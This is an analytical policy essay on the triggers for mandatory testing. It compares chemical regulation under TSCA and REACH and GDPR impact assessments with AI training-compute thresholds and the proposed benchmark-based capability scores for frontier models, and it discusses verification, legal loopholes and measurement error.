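A court case shows how much work a single test can involve. In March 2022 the EPA ordered several companies to feed northern bobwhite quail 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a liquid used in chemical production, to find out whether long-term exposure affects the reproduction of birds. The agency had monitoring data showing the chemical in soil and water but no long-term data for birds. The companies' trade association sued. In July 2024, four and a half years after the EPA named the chemical a high priority, Judge Henderson (2024) sent the order back in *Vinyl Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*, because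 the agency had relied partly on material that it didn't disclose until after the lawsuit began. The EPA no longer had to prove that the chemical might be harmful before ordering a test, but it still had to prove with public evidence that the test was needed.

Some legislators want to make the power harder to use. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Discussion Draft of Legislation to Modernize the Toxic Substances Control Act* (2026) would require the EPA, when it uses the route based on quantity, to show both substantial release into the environment and substantial human exposure, where either is now enough. The EPA would also have to make extra findings before issuing the newer kind of order, though not a finding of risk. According to *Proposed TSCA Amendments* (2026), neither the House nor the Senate had formally introduced its draft by late March. The drafts were written partly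 because the EPA's power to charge companies fees was due to expire. Bergeson (2026) reported in September, in *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*, that a stopgap law had extended that power.

The 2016 reform also lets the EPA order tests to decide which chemicals deserve priority, but the agency may not use that power to avoid all this work by requiring a minimum set of data for chemicals in general. The EU had already built its system on such a requirement.

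### REACH and its tonnage bands

REACH, adopted in 2006, is the EU's main chemicals regulation. A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data about its hazards. One article is headed "No data, no market". The data requirements are cumulative and rise with the tonnage, as Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, HSENI, explains.

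| Tonnes a year, per company | What the company has to supply |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Physical properties and basic hazard data, such as whether the substance causes mutations in bacteria |
| 10 or more | The above, further tests such as a 28-day animal study, and a chemical safety report |
| 100 or more | The above, and proposals for longer studies, such as a 90-day one |
| 1,000 or more | The above, and proposals for the most demanding studies, which can include a long-term cancer study |

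A company can work out the figure in the left-hand column from its own production plans before any testing, and an inspector can check it against sales and customs records. A company that reaches the next band has to tell the agency immediately, according to reachonline.eu's *Title-II*. The regulator doesn't have to suspect that the substance is harmful or make a case for the basic tests, and a company that lacks the data is responsible for getting it.

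Tonnage is a proxy for how much of a substance could reach people, but it indicates almost nothing about how harmful each gram is. A company can make 900 kilograms a year of something very toxic without registering it, while a fairly harmless substance sold in very large quantities faces the full set of requirements. Tonnage is also counted per company, so if twelve importers each bring in 900 kilograms a year, nearly 11 tonnes enter the EU and none of them has to register.

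REACH corrects for this in places. The precise requirements also depend on use and exposure, according to reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI*. In the lowest band, a substance that was already on the market before REACH needs the whole basic package only if it meets at least one of two criteria, according to Ireland's regulator, HSA. Otherwise it needs only data on its physical properties. The criteria rest on predictions. One is met, for instance, if a computer model or other evidence suggests that the substance is likely to cause cancer. So within the lowest band, the trigger depends on a prediction of toxicity that doesn't require a new test.

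Companies also have to submit information they already have, even if their tonnage band doesn't require it. ECHA's *Steps to gather information for low tonnage substances* (2017) tells small producers to submit all the relevant information they have. This makes it harder to hide a bad result, but it could also discourage small producers from running optional tests, since they would have to report whatever they found.

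The bands give companies a reason to watch their output. A producer at 9.5 tonnes that accepts one more order may owe a new set of tests, so it might turn the order down or pass it to a sister company with room below the threshold. It is hard to tell from registrations how often this happens, because a producer may stop at 9.5 tonnes for lack of demand. Turning away orders costs money, so most companies probably won't do it for long if demand is growing. A producer that does hold back also puts less of the chemical into the world, which is part of the rule's purpose. Passing orders to a sister company is more troubling because the total amount stays the same.

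### Impact assessments under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 35, as paraphrased in legalguide.ie's *High Risk Holders*, requires an organisation to carry out an impact assessment before it processes personal data in a way that is "likely to result in a high risk" to people's rights and freedoms. The assessment is a written study of what the organisation plans to do, what could go wrong and what it will do about it. Read literally, the rule means that the organisation needs some idea of the risk before it knows whether it has to assess that risk.

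The word "likely" keeps this from being truly circular, because the duty depends on a forecast of risk. An organisation can therefore owe an assessment that ends up finding little risk. In practice, it is hard to make the forecast without first doing much of the assessment.

Article 35 settles some cases itself, such as systematic and extensive profiling that leads to decisions with legal effects. It also tells national regulators to publish lists of processing that always needs an assessment, and SCL's *When to Conduct DPIAs?* explains that they have to coordinate the drafts where the processing affects several countries. For other cases there is a checklist. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)*, which the EU's data protection regulators issued jointly in 2017, set out nine criteria:

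- evaluation or scoring of people
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects
- systematic monitoring
- sensitive data
- large scale
- matching or combining datasets
- vulnerable people, such as children or employees
- innovative technology
- processing that can keep people from using a right, a service or a contract

As a rule of thumb, a project that meets two of these needs an assessment. Meeting one can be enough, and an organisation whose project meets two can skip the assessment if it still thinks the risk is low and writes down why. Because the threshold is flexible, people summarise it differently. Schlehahn (2019), writing from a German data protection authority, put it at "one or several".

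Suppose a company wants to record everything its employees do on their computers. That is systematic monitoring, and employees count as vulnerable because they can't easily refuse their employer. The plan meets two criteria, so the company should do the assessment. The company can work this out in a few minutes from its plan alone. A magazine that emails the same newsletter to a million subscribers meets only the criterion about scale and can probably skip the assessment.

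The burden is on the organisation, as in REACH, but nobody has to measure anything. A regulator can later check whether the company monitors its staff, which is much easier than establishing whether the monitoring did harm. An organisation that fails to carry out a required assessment can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover. The weakness is that organisations fill in the checklist themselves, and "large scale" has no numerical threshold. The criteria are also broad enough to cover many harmless projects. That is tolerable because an impact assessment mostly takes staff time, whereas fully evaluating a harmless AI model would cost much more.

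### Where AI models are different

A molecule doesn't change after someone tests it, so a good 1990 study of a solvent is still informative, and it also covers the same solvent from any other factory. American law therefore lets a company skip a required test if another has already submitted data on an equivalent chemical, and the company then pays a share of the cost. AI developers can't pool their tests so easily, because each model is different. Their results can also go out of date, because a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools after the evaluation.

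Chemical tests are also more standardized than AI tests. Most of the tests in the EPA's orders come from numbered international guidelines, so a company knows what it has to do and a regulator can tell whether it did it. No comparable guidelines exist for testing whether a model would help someone make a virus. A law that copied REACH could easily specify when a developer has to test but leave open what counts as a test.

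Tonnage has no exact counterpart in AI. It works in REACH because someone has to make and ship every tonne, so the quantity grows with the number of people who could be exposed. A developer trains a model once and can then copy it almost for free. Training compute, which the AI Act uses for its presumption, is a proxy for what the model can do, not for how many people will encounter it. The number of users is the closest counterpart to tonnage, but a model might harm the public during testing, whereas a chemical that never leaves the laboratory in quantity is unlikely to.

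Delay also matters more for AI. A ten-year wait for a testing rule was a failure even for chemicals, but the chemical was usually still on sale by the end, whereas a leading AI model would have been replaced many times.

The GDPR checklist is easier to adapt to AI in this respect, because an organisation can complete it in an afternoon. But most of its questions are about the organisation's own choices, such as whose data to collect and how to use it. An AI developer could answer questions about its training data and tools just as quickly, because it chooses them, but it doesn't choose most of the capabilities the model turns out to have.

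## Training compute as a trigger

A developer chooses how much computing to pay for, though it can't choose exactly what its model will be able to do. It therefore knows the amount of computing before any test, as a chemical company knows its planned tonnage. The AI Act's presumption starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, and the California and New York laws use 10²⁶. How well a compute threshold works depends on whether people can count the operations reliably and how much they can still learn about a model from the count.

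### Two ways to count

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × training time × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is usually between 20% and 60%, because chips spend a lot of time waiting for data or for earlier calculations to finish.

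The other method starts from the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one, a model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU's threshold. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. The hardware formula would give the same total if they ran for about 67 days at 40% utilisation.

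Training a hypothetical model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP according to the formula, a bit less than two-thirds of the EU's threshold. A developer with 2,048 of the same chips, again at 40% utilisation, could train it in about 89 days.

Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula counts only those. A model as big as Llama 3.1 405B that used a tenth of its parameters on each token would need only 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same text, which would put it below the line.

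The two methods agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues had both estimates for 23 models, and the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They suggest that developers report both estimates and use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If one method gave 0.9 × 10²⁵ and the other 1.26 × 10²⁵, the official figure would be about 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is just over the threshold, but few models will be that close.

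### Which operations belong in the total

People disagree about what to count as training compute, though the arithmetic is easy once that is settled. The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Recital 111 includes pre-training, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of chosen examples) and the generation of synthetic data (training material that a model has written). Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule, which would count a computation only if it directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of that model. They would leave out abandoned experiments and the generation of synthetic data that another developer could reuse, although they acknowledge that excluding such data is hard to reconcile with the recital.

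In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) propose counting only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance is about pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. That was a sensible simplification in 2024, but post-training, everything a developer does to a model after pre-training, has grown since. DeepSeek spent about 20% of its R1 model's compute on post-training. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that compute for training models to reason was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months. That pace can't last long, but a count that ignored post-training could now miss a large part of the compute used.

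Whether a combined model crosses the EU's threshold can depend on how training compute is defined. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Adding up the parts gives 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, far above the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the largest part, which gives 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and leaves the model below it. They admit that this might let a developer hide compute, but they had seen no evidence of anyone doing so.

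### Why compute escapes the circle

None of these disputes reintroduces the circularity, because nobody has to run the finished model to settle them. The developer makes the relevant decisions before training and has to track them anyway because the chips are so expensive.

Erben and colleagues trace how a developer learns how much compute a training run will use. Three to twelve months before training, it knows roughly how large the model will be and the most compute it could have. One to three months before, it has a design and an approximate amount of data. Small-scale experiments then refine the estimate, and finally the company settles the configuration and commits the chips. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission at this last point, because by then the estimate is reliable and the company hasn't yet spent most of the money. They place this point a few days to two weeks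 before training in one passage, but up to four weeks before in another. Either way, training usually takes another two to six months, which gives the regulator time to find testers.

An early notification gives little information about risk, however, because the model does not exist yet. A developer that wants to rebut the presumption at this stage could at least point to similar existing models. Erben and colleagues want further reports after training and when the model is final.

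A compute threshold is harder to apply to continuous training. If a company keeps updating one model indefinitely, its total training compute rises gradually, and no single decision takes it over the threshold. Under the approach suggested in the study, such a company would notify the Commission once it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

### What an outsider can verify

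A dishonest developer could understate a training run or not report it at all. The easiest way to check a declared figure is to compare the results of the two formulas. A company that understates its chips also has to understate its parameters or data by the same proportion and keep its figures consistent with its energy use, which a careful company could do. Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, so a small mismatch doesn't prove that a declaration is false. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of a breach.

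Cloud companies offer a more independent check, since they bill developers for the chips and know how many each customer had and for how long. Their records give an upper limit on training compute, because the customer may have used some of that time for other work. But a developer could split its training among several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and it is unclear whether the AI Act lets the Commission demand such records.

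Finding an undeclared training run requires finding the chips it uses. The study suggests doing this through a register of large clusters, identity checks on big cloud customers and protection for whistleblowers. How well these measures work depends on the compute threshold. At 40% utilisation, training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, which few organisations have. At 10²⁵ FLOP it takes about 3,200, so many more organisations could be responsible for an undeclared run.

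Other proposals would give outsiders access to developers' internal information. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to disclose regularly how they use their compute and an independent auditor to verify the disclosures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access similar to that of the company's internal risk teams. Such access would be a better check than any formula, but it depends on the company's consent unless a law requires it.

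### The argument over using it as a filter

Heim and Koessler would use training compute only as a first filter, a position Koessler also took in work with Schuett and Anderljung. They argue that no other measure available that early works better, since capability tests come later and nobody can count users before a release. Compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold puts the burden mainly on companies that can afford it. Heim and Koessler would accept some precautions based on compute alone, as long as developers can drop any that prove unnecessary.

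Heim and Koessler also think a compute line is hard to evade, because with a given design and training method, a developer that uses less compute gets a worse model. This rests on scaling laws, the statistical regularities that link training compute to how well a model predicts text. The argument assumes that the design and method stay fixed. Heim and Koessler recognise that methods improve, but they describe this as gradual progress across the field and distinguish it from evasion. For a regulator, the result is the same, since an equally capable model can then fall below the line.

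Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She doubted that compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete, partly because many techniques improve a model without adding to its training compute. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the limited purpose they give a threshold, which is to select models for a closer look. That is a good answer to the complaint that compute is imprecise, because later tests will clear any harmless models the threshold selects. But if the threshold misses the most capable models, nobody will test them later, and the risk of missing them is the part of Hooker's objection that has held up best.

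Epoch AI, writing with contributors to a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, divides the problem into three parts. The first is that some training operations improve a model far more than others. OpenAI's o1 was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning, which probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, rose from 48% for GPT-4o to 77% for o1. Epoch thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if used for more pre-training. The jump is too large to dismiss, though the comparison is imperfect because o1 also took longer on each answer and the compute figures are informed guesses.

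Its second point is that much of the relevant compute goes into other models. A developer may train a separate "reward model" to grade the main model's answers, or generate data with a model from another company. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training. The third point is that users increasingly work with models that have tools, such as a web browser or a place to run code, and these tools can improve the results considerably without any training.

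Even so, Epoch doesn't recommend abandoning compute as a trigger. Developers allocate compute before training, auditors can check it afterwards, and the companies that spend the most on it will probably keep producing the most capable models. However, those models may not be the ones trained with the most compute.

### Legal ways under the line

Developers use most of these techniques to save money, and would do so even if no law mentioned compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examined the AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. They found four techniques that also take a model out of a law's scope, and suggested a fix for each.

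The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to train a model to just under it and then add the rest of the compute as fine-tuning. The AI Act largely deals with this by counting cumulative compute. For laws that don't, Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They derive the figure from a scaling law in which a model's error on test data is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.15. Error has to fall by about 2% before anyone can be confident that the improvement isn't noise, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or about 1.144, times the original compute. They round this 14.4% increase up to 15%.

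The rule exempts the many people who make small adjustments to published models. But the scaling law describes ordinary pre-training. The extra training that turned GPT-4o into o1 probably used less than 10% of GPT-4o's training compute, so the rule would not have covered one of the largest improvements of its time.

Distillation is a bigger problem. A small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "teacher" and can end up nearly as good with much less compute. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing models typically cut the compute needed by up to a factor of ten. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, uses it to make a student with 5 × 10²⁴, and releases only the student. The model the public sees is then below the EU's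 threshold.

They propose two repairs. The first would cover any student model whose teacher was above the compute threshold. The second would divide the threshold by ten for models trained this way, which in the EU would mean 10²⁴ FLOP. The first seems better targeted, but a developer may have used another company's model as the teacher without knowing how much compute went into training it. Erben and colleagues considered counting the teacher's compute toward the student's total and concluded that nobody can say how much of it carries over to the student.

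Developers can also enlarge a trained model by adding new parameters, which saves between 20% and 76% of the compute needed to train a model of the same size from scratch. For models enlarged this way, Pistillo and Villalobos would lower the compute threshold to a half or even a fifth of its normal level.

The last technique moves computing from training to use. If a model does 100 to 1,000 times as much computing per request, for instance by trying many answers and choosing the best, it can match a model that had about 100 times as much training compute. The savings in training compute can be larger in mathematics and coding. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra computing into an equivalent amount of training. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that did 1,000 times the normal computing per request would then count as having 10²⁶, and the AI Act's presumption would apply. Developers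 have some reason to limit this technique, because they pay for the extra computing on each request.

A rule that covers every student model whose teacher was above the threshold requires only the teacher's compute figure. The other repairs, for reused models, enlarged models and extra computing per request, all depend on a conversion rate between a technique and the training compute it replaces. That rate varies with the technique, the task and the year, so finding the right one for a particular model requires measuring how good the model is, which brings back the circularity. A legislature can avoid this by writing a fixed rate into the law, but that rate would be wrong for many models. The amount of computing per request also can't be known in advance, because a developer can change it after release.

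### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how much compute the leading models had used, because developers keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. As the Chinese news site 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan explained that growth in capabilities had come to depend mostly on better algorithms. He thought a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶ operations.

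His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models had used considerably less than that. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said relying on 10²⁶ FLOPs alone had left the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 outside the scope of regulation.

A legal duty that applies to each model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have missed most of one leading developer's releases in 2026. Duties that apply to the whole company are less likely to miss a developer, because one model above the threshold may be enough to cover the company, and California's definition also takes account of revenue. But a company that followed the path Kaplan describes could eventually have no model above the threshold.

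Neither man gave a compute figure for any particular model. "Most" also allows for exceptions, which could be the models that matter most. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had probably used more than 10²⁶. If so, a threshold of 10²⁶ would still have covered those models. According to the same discussion, McCandlish clarified that the figures include post-training, so the models were not below the threshold merely because Anthropic had left post-training out.

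Anthropic has some interest in looking efficient, but the disclosure also weakens the case for a rule that exempts most of its models. McCandlish said that a lower threshold would probably affect Anthropic more than most other developers, and that the company thought this reasonable. This makes the claim easier to believe, but audited figures would be stronger evidence.

The disclosure also undermines one of the checks that Erben and colleagues proposed, to look for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Kaplan and McCandlish both said that outsiders had tended to overestimate Anthropic's compute. The LessWrong commenter had put one series of Claude models at 3 × 10²⁶ and now considered a figure about four times lower. A regulator reasoning the same way might have wrongly accused a company of under-reporting. The check would still have drawn attention to a very capable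 model, which may be more useful than catching a false declaration.

### How fast a fixed line goes stale

Each year, algorithmic progress reduces the compute developers need to reach a given level of capability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale and estimates that this requirement falls about sixfold a year. Such estimates are uncertain, so the table also shows results for half that rate.

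| Years after a capability first takes 10²⁶ FLOP | Compute needed at sixfold yearly progress | Compute needed at threefold yearly progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |

At the faster rate, sixfold progress a year, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 15 months. At the slower rate, this takes about 25 months, which is still fast compared with the pace of legislation. Parliament and the Council can take six months to object to a new AI Act threshold, and in that time the faster rate would cut the compute needed by a factor of about 2.4.

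These are averages for the field, and progress at one company may be faster or come in sudden jumps. Training compute for notable models also grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2018 and 2024. If that rate had continued alongside sixfold algorithmic gains, algorithms would account for about 55% of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* guesses a somewhat higher share, perhaps 60% to 80%.

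A fixed line therefore becomes both too broad and too narrow. As developers train bigger models, more of them cross it, including many that are no longer remarkable. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will be above the EU's line by the end of 2028. Meanwhile, models below the line gain capabilities that only models above it once had. Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, is still well above 10²⁵, but a 2026 frontier model trained with less compute than that could be far more capable.

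Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but makes the second worse. In 2025 Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ because they expected 10²⁵ to cover more models than the AI Office could handle. They warned that the whole approach could fail if algorithms improved faster than compute grew, but thought at the time that compute was still growing faster. If the Commission had taken their advice, the presumption would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026.

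### Would 10²⁵ be better for the United States?

Since June 2026, Anthropic has argued for a training compute threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations for large developers. A draft federal bill reportedly takes the same approach. David Sacks, an investor who has advised the White House on AI, has reportedly objected that it would cover startups.

The cost of training partly supports his objection. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of around $100 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, which suggests about $10 million for one trained with 10²⁵ at 2024 prices. Computing has become cheaper since. A well-funded startup could afford to train the smaller model, and two weeks of specialist testing would be a much greater burden for it than for Anthropic.

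But the bill refers to "large developers" in order to exempt small companies. If it defines "large" well, a startup could train a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and have no testing duties. The objection is then about how the bill defines a large developer, and whether a fast-growing company would meet that definition before it was ready.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would cover more Claude models, though nobody outside Anthropic can say how many without figures for each model. The lower threshold would also need revising soon, because if algorithms improve sixfold a year, the change offsets only about 15 months of progress. It would still not cover the fifteen-person virology laboratory, whose model is far below either threshold and whose developer is small.

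### Compute on the four questions

The main strength of training compute as a trigger is timing. A developer knows roughly how much compute a training run will use weeks or months before it starts, so the testing duty can be in place before there is a model that could do any harm. A trigger that relies on measuring a finished model cannot apply that early.

Training compute is also fairly easy to verify, at least for very large runs. It is a physical quantity that leaves bills and energy records, and two independent formulas for calculating it should roughly agree. But an outsider still needs access to those records, and at present developers mostly decide who gets it.

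A training compute threshold is less resistant to gaming than its supporters expected in 2024. Few companies would train a worse model to avoid a test, because that would be costly, but distillation and better algorithms let a company stay below the threshold with a model that is just as good. These methods also save money, so a developer may use them without intending to avoid the law.

Training compute has weakened as a trigger mainly because it tracks capability less well than it used to. A large training run is still a good reason to test a model, but regulators can no longer safely assume that a model from a small run is behind the frontier. A legislature can keep a compute threshold useful for a while by lowering it regularly, but this means testing a growing number of ordinary models.

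## Measured capability as a trigger

A compute threshold can miss a capable model such as DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters on each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) compared the two models on four benchmarks in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, and DeepSeek-V3 came out well ahead. It also beat OpenAI's GPT-4o overall, which Llama did not. A trigger based on measured capability could have picked out DeepSeek-V3.

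The study, written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, is the most developed plan for turning the AI Act's phrase "high-impact capabilities" into a number developers can calculate. It has no legal force, since Article 51 still contains only the compute figure, but it is specific enough to test on real and hypothetical models.

### One number from four tests

Under the plan, the regulator keeps a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The study's example has four benchmarks and 33 models from eight companies. MMLU-Pro is a broad set of academic questions with ten answer options each. GPQA-diamond consists of science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour. MATH-level-5 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark, and HumanEval consists of short programming tasks. The full set of benchmarks would add parts of two that test models as agents.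 SWE-bench Verified uses real software bugs, and MLE-bench uses machine-learning engineering problems.

To combine the results, Hobbhahn and colleagues use principal component analysis, a standard way to summarise a table with many columns. The method rescales each column so that the average model gets zero and every column has the same spread, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that separates the models most widely. Applied to a class's marks in four subjects, it would probably produce something like overall academic ability, because pupils who are good at one subject tend to be good at the others. AI models show the same pattern. The first weighted sum accounted for 69% of the variation in the table, and the next two for 18% and 6%.

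The resulting formula is:

score = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The formula takes each benchmark result as a fraction, so 70% is 0.70. Subtracting 5.25 gives the average model in the table a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest multiplier because the models' results varied least on it, so a one-point difference there counts for more. After this adjustment for spread, each benchmark contributes about a quarter of the total.

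Because the weights are so even, Hobbhahn and colleagues also offer a simpler version, which can be just the plain average of the four results. On the study's data, the average puts the same nine models at or above GPT-4o as the formula does. A regulator who had to explain the rule to a judge would probably prefer the average.

### Where the line comes from

Hobbhahn and colleagues set the cutoff score by choosing a reference model. Any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. They use GPT-4o, which scores 0.99 (or 0.98 with the rounded weights above), but call this choice arbitrary. By July 2025, they thought OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic reference.

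The choice of reference model matters much more than the choice between the formula and the average. With GPT-4o as the reference, nine of the 33 models qualify. With o1-preview, an early version of o1, only two do. The formula ranks the models, but a person still has to decide how far down the ranking "most advanced" extends. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the regulator.

Using a reference model avoids one common problem with benchmarks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that benchmark scores show roughly which of two models is better but not by how much, since a small difference in score could reflect a huge difference in ability or almost none. The AI Act's definition depends only on whether a model matches or exceeds others, so a rough order is enough. The weighted sum is more vulnerable to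 this problem, because it lets a gain of eight points on GPQA-diamond offset a loss of ten on MMLU-Pro, and nobody knows whether those represent equal amounts of ability.

Every six months, the regulator would replace benchmarks that had become too easy, revise the instructions for running the tests and set the threshold between the weakest of the most advanced models and the strongest of the rest. A model could then leave the class because its rivals had improved, as the Act's definition implies. But if each update needed its own delegated act, the Parliament and the Council could take the whole six months to decide whether to object.

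### A screen in three steps

Most models are nowhere near the frontier, and running six benchmarks on all of them would waste money. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore propose a screen that starts with the cheapest tests:

1. Run the model on MMLU-Pro. If it scores below 65%, stop.
2. Run it on GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5. If it scores below 40% on the first or 45% on the second, stop.
3. Run the remaining benchmarks, calculate the overall score and compare it with the line.

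The percentages are illustrative. To keep costs down, the study suggests treating a benchmark as too expensive if it costs more than about $1,000 to run or takes one skilled person more than three days. For a benchmark over either limit, the regulator would pick a fixed subset of the tasks, such as 50 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. Running all six benchmarks in the basket would then cost at most about $6,000 and take at most 18 working days. The $6,000 is 2% of what the fifteen-person virology laboratory spent on training.

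The screen works well on most of the 33 models in the table. The first step removes 19 of them, and the second removes three more, including Llama 3.1 405B. Of the 11 that remain, nine are at or above the line. Neither step removes a model that reaches the line on the overall score.

DeepSeek-R1, among the strongest open models of early 2025, finished 31st out of 33 in the study, with 50% on MMLU-Pro and 7% on GPQA-diamond. The model reasons at length before it answers, and it kept using up its token allowance before it submitted anything. Hobbhahn and colleagues report this openly, calling the run broken and the whole table a proof of concept. But a developer that made the same mistake in good faith would have stopped at the first step, with a document that appeared to show its model was ordinary.

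### Eight points on one test

Suppose a company tests a new model, and it scores 70% on MMLU-Pro, 50% on GPQA-diamond, 55% on MATH-level-5 and 88% on HumanEval. The model passes the first two steps of the screen. The table shows its overall score on the four-benchmark formula, and what happens if its GPQA-diamond result were 42% instead.

| Benchmark | Multiplier | First result | Adds | Second result | Adds |
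|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.70 | 1.820 | 0.70 | 1.820 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.50 | 1.635 | 0.42 | 1.373 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.55 | 1.265 | 0.55 | 1.265 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.88 | 1.742 | 0.88 | 1.742 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
| **Score** | | | **1.21** | | **0.95** |

The first score is above GPT-4o's and the second is below. The model still passes every earlier step with the lower GPQA-diamond score, so nothing in the record looks odd. GPQA-diamond has 198 questions, so the company's legal duties depend on about 16 answers. The early steps are even more sensitive. If the model had scored just over five points lower on MMLU-Pro, the company would never have run the other tests.

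Any threshold produces close cases, so it matters how often measurement error decides them. In some tests of this in the study's annexes, Hobbhahn and colleagues changed the data and checked how much the ranking of the models moved. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of models and 0 when they are unrelated. Adding random errors of typically 2.5 percentage points to every result gave a tau of 0.97, and errors of 5 points gave 0.91. For errors of 10 points, the study reports two values, 0.72 and 0.82.

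Removing any one benchmark left tau at 0.91 or higher, and removing two left it between 0.80 and 0.88. The choice of models mattered even less. When Hobbhahn and colleagues removed 20 of the 33 at random, the average tau was 0.98, and with only three models left, it was still 0.81.

They conclude that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. That seems fair for ranking, since errors of 5 points swap only about 23 of the 528 pairs of models. But a legal duty depends on which side of the line a particular model falls. Independent errors of 2.5 points on each benchmark typically move the total by about 0.13. Mistral Large, the model just below GPT-4o in the table, is only 0.05 away, a gap that three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would close. The tests also add errors at random, whereas a developer trying to stay below the line would introduce only errors that lower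 the total.

### Would developers run the tests anyway?

The plan avoids circularity only if somebody runs the first test without already knowing that the model is capable. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is a small demand because developers typically run such benchmarks anyway. They give no figures, but the claim is easy to believe of the companies in their table, which use benchmark scores to advertise. However, all 33 models come from well-known companies and had already been released, so the table is weak evidence about other developers.

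A small developer with a specialised product has much less reason to run these tests. The virology laboratory's customers want to know whether its model understands viruses, and a score in competition mathematics wouldn't help sell the model. The laboratory might run only a biology benchmark.

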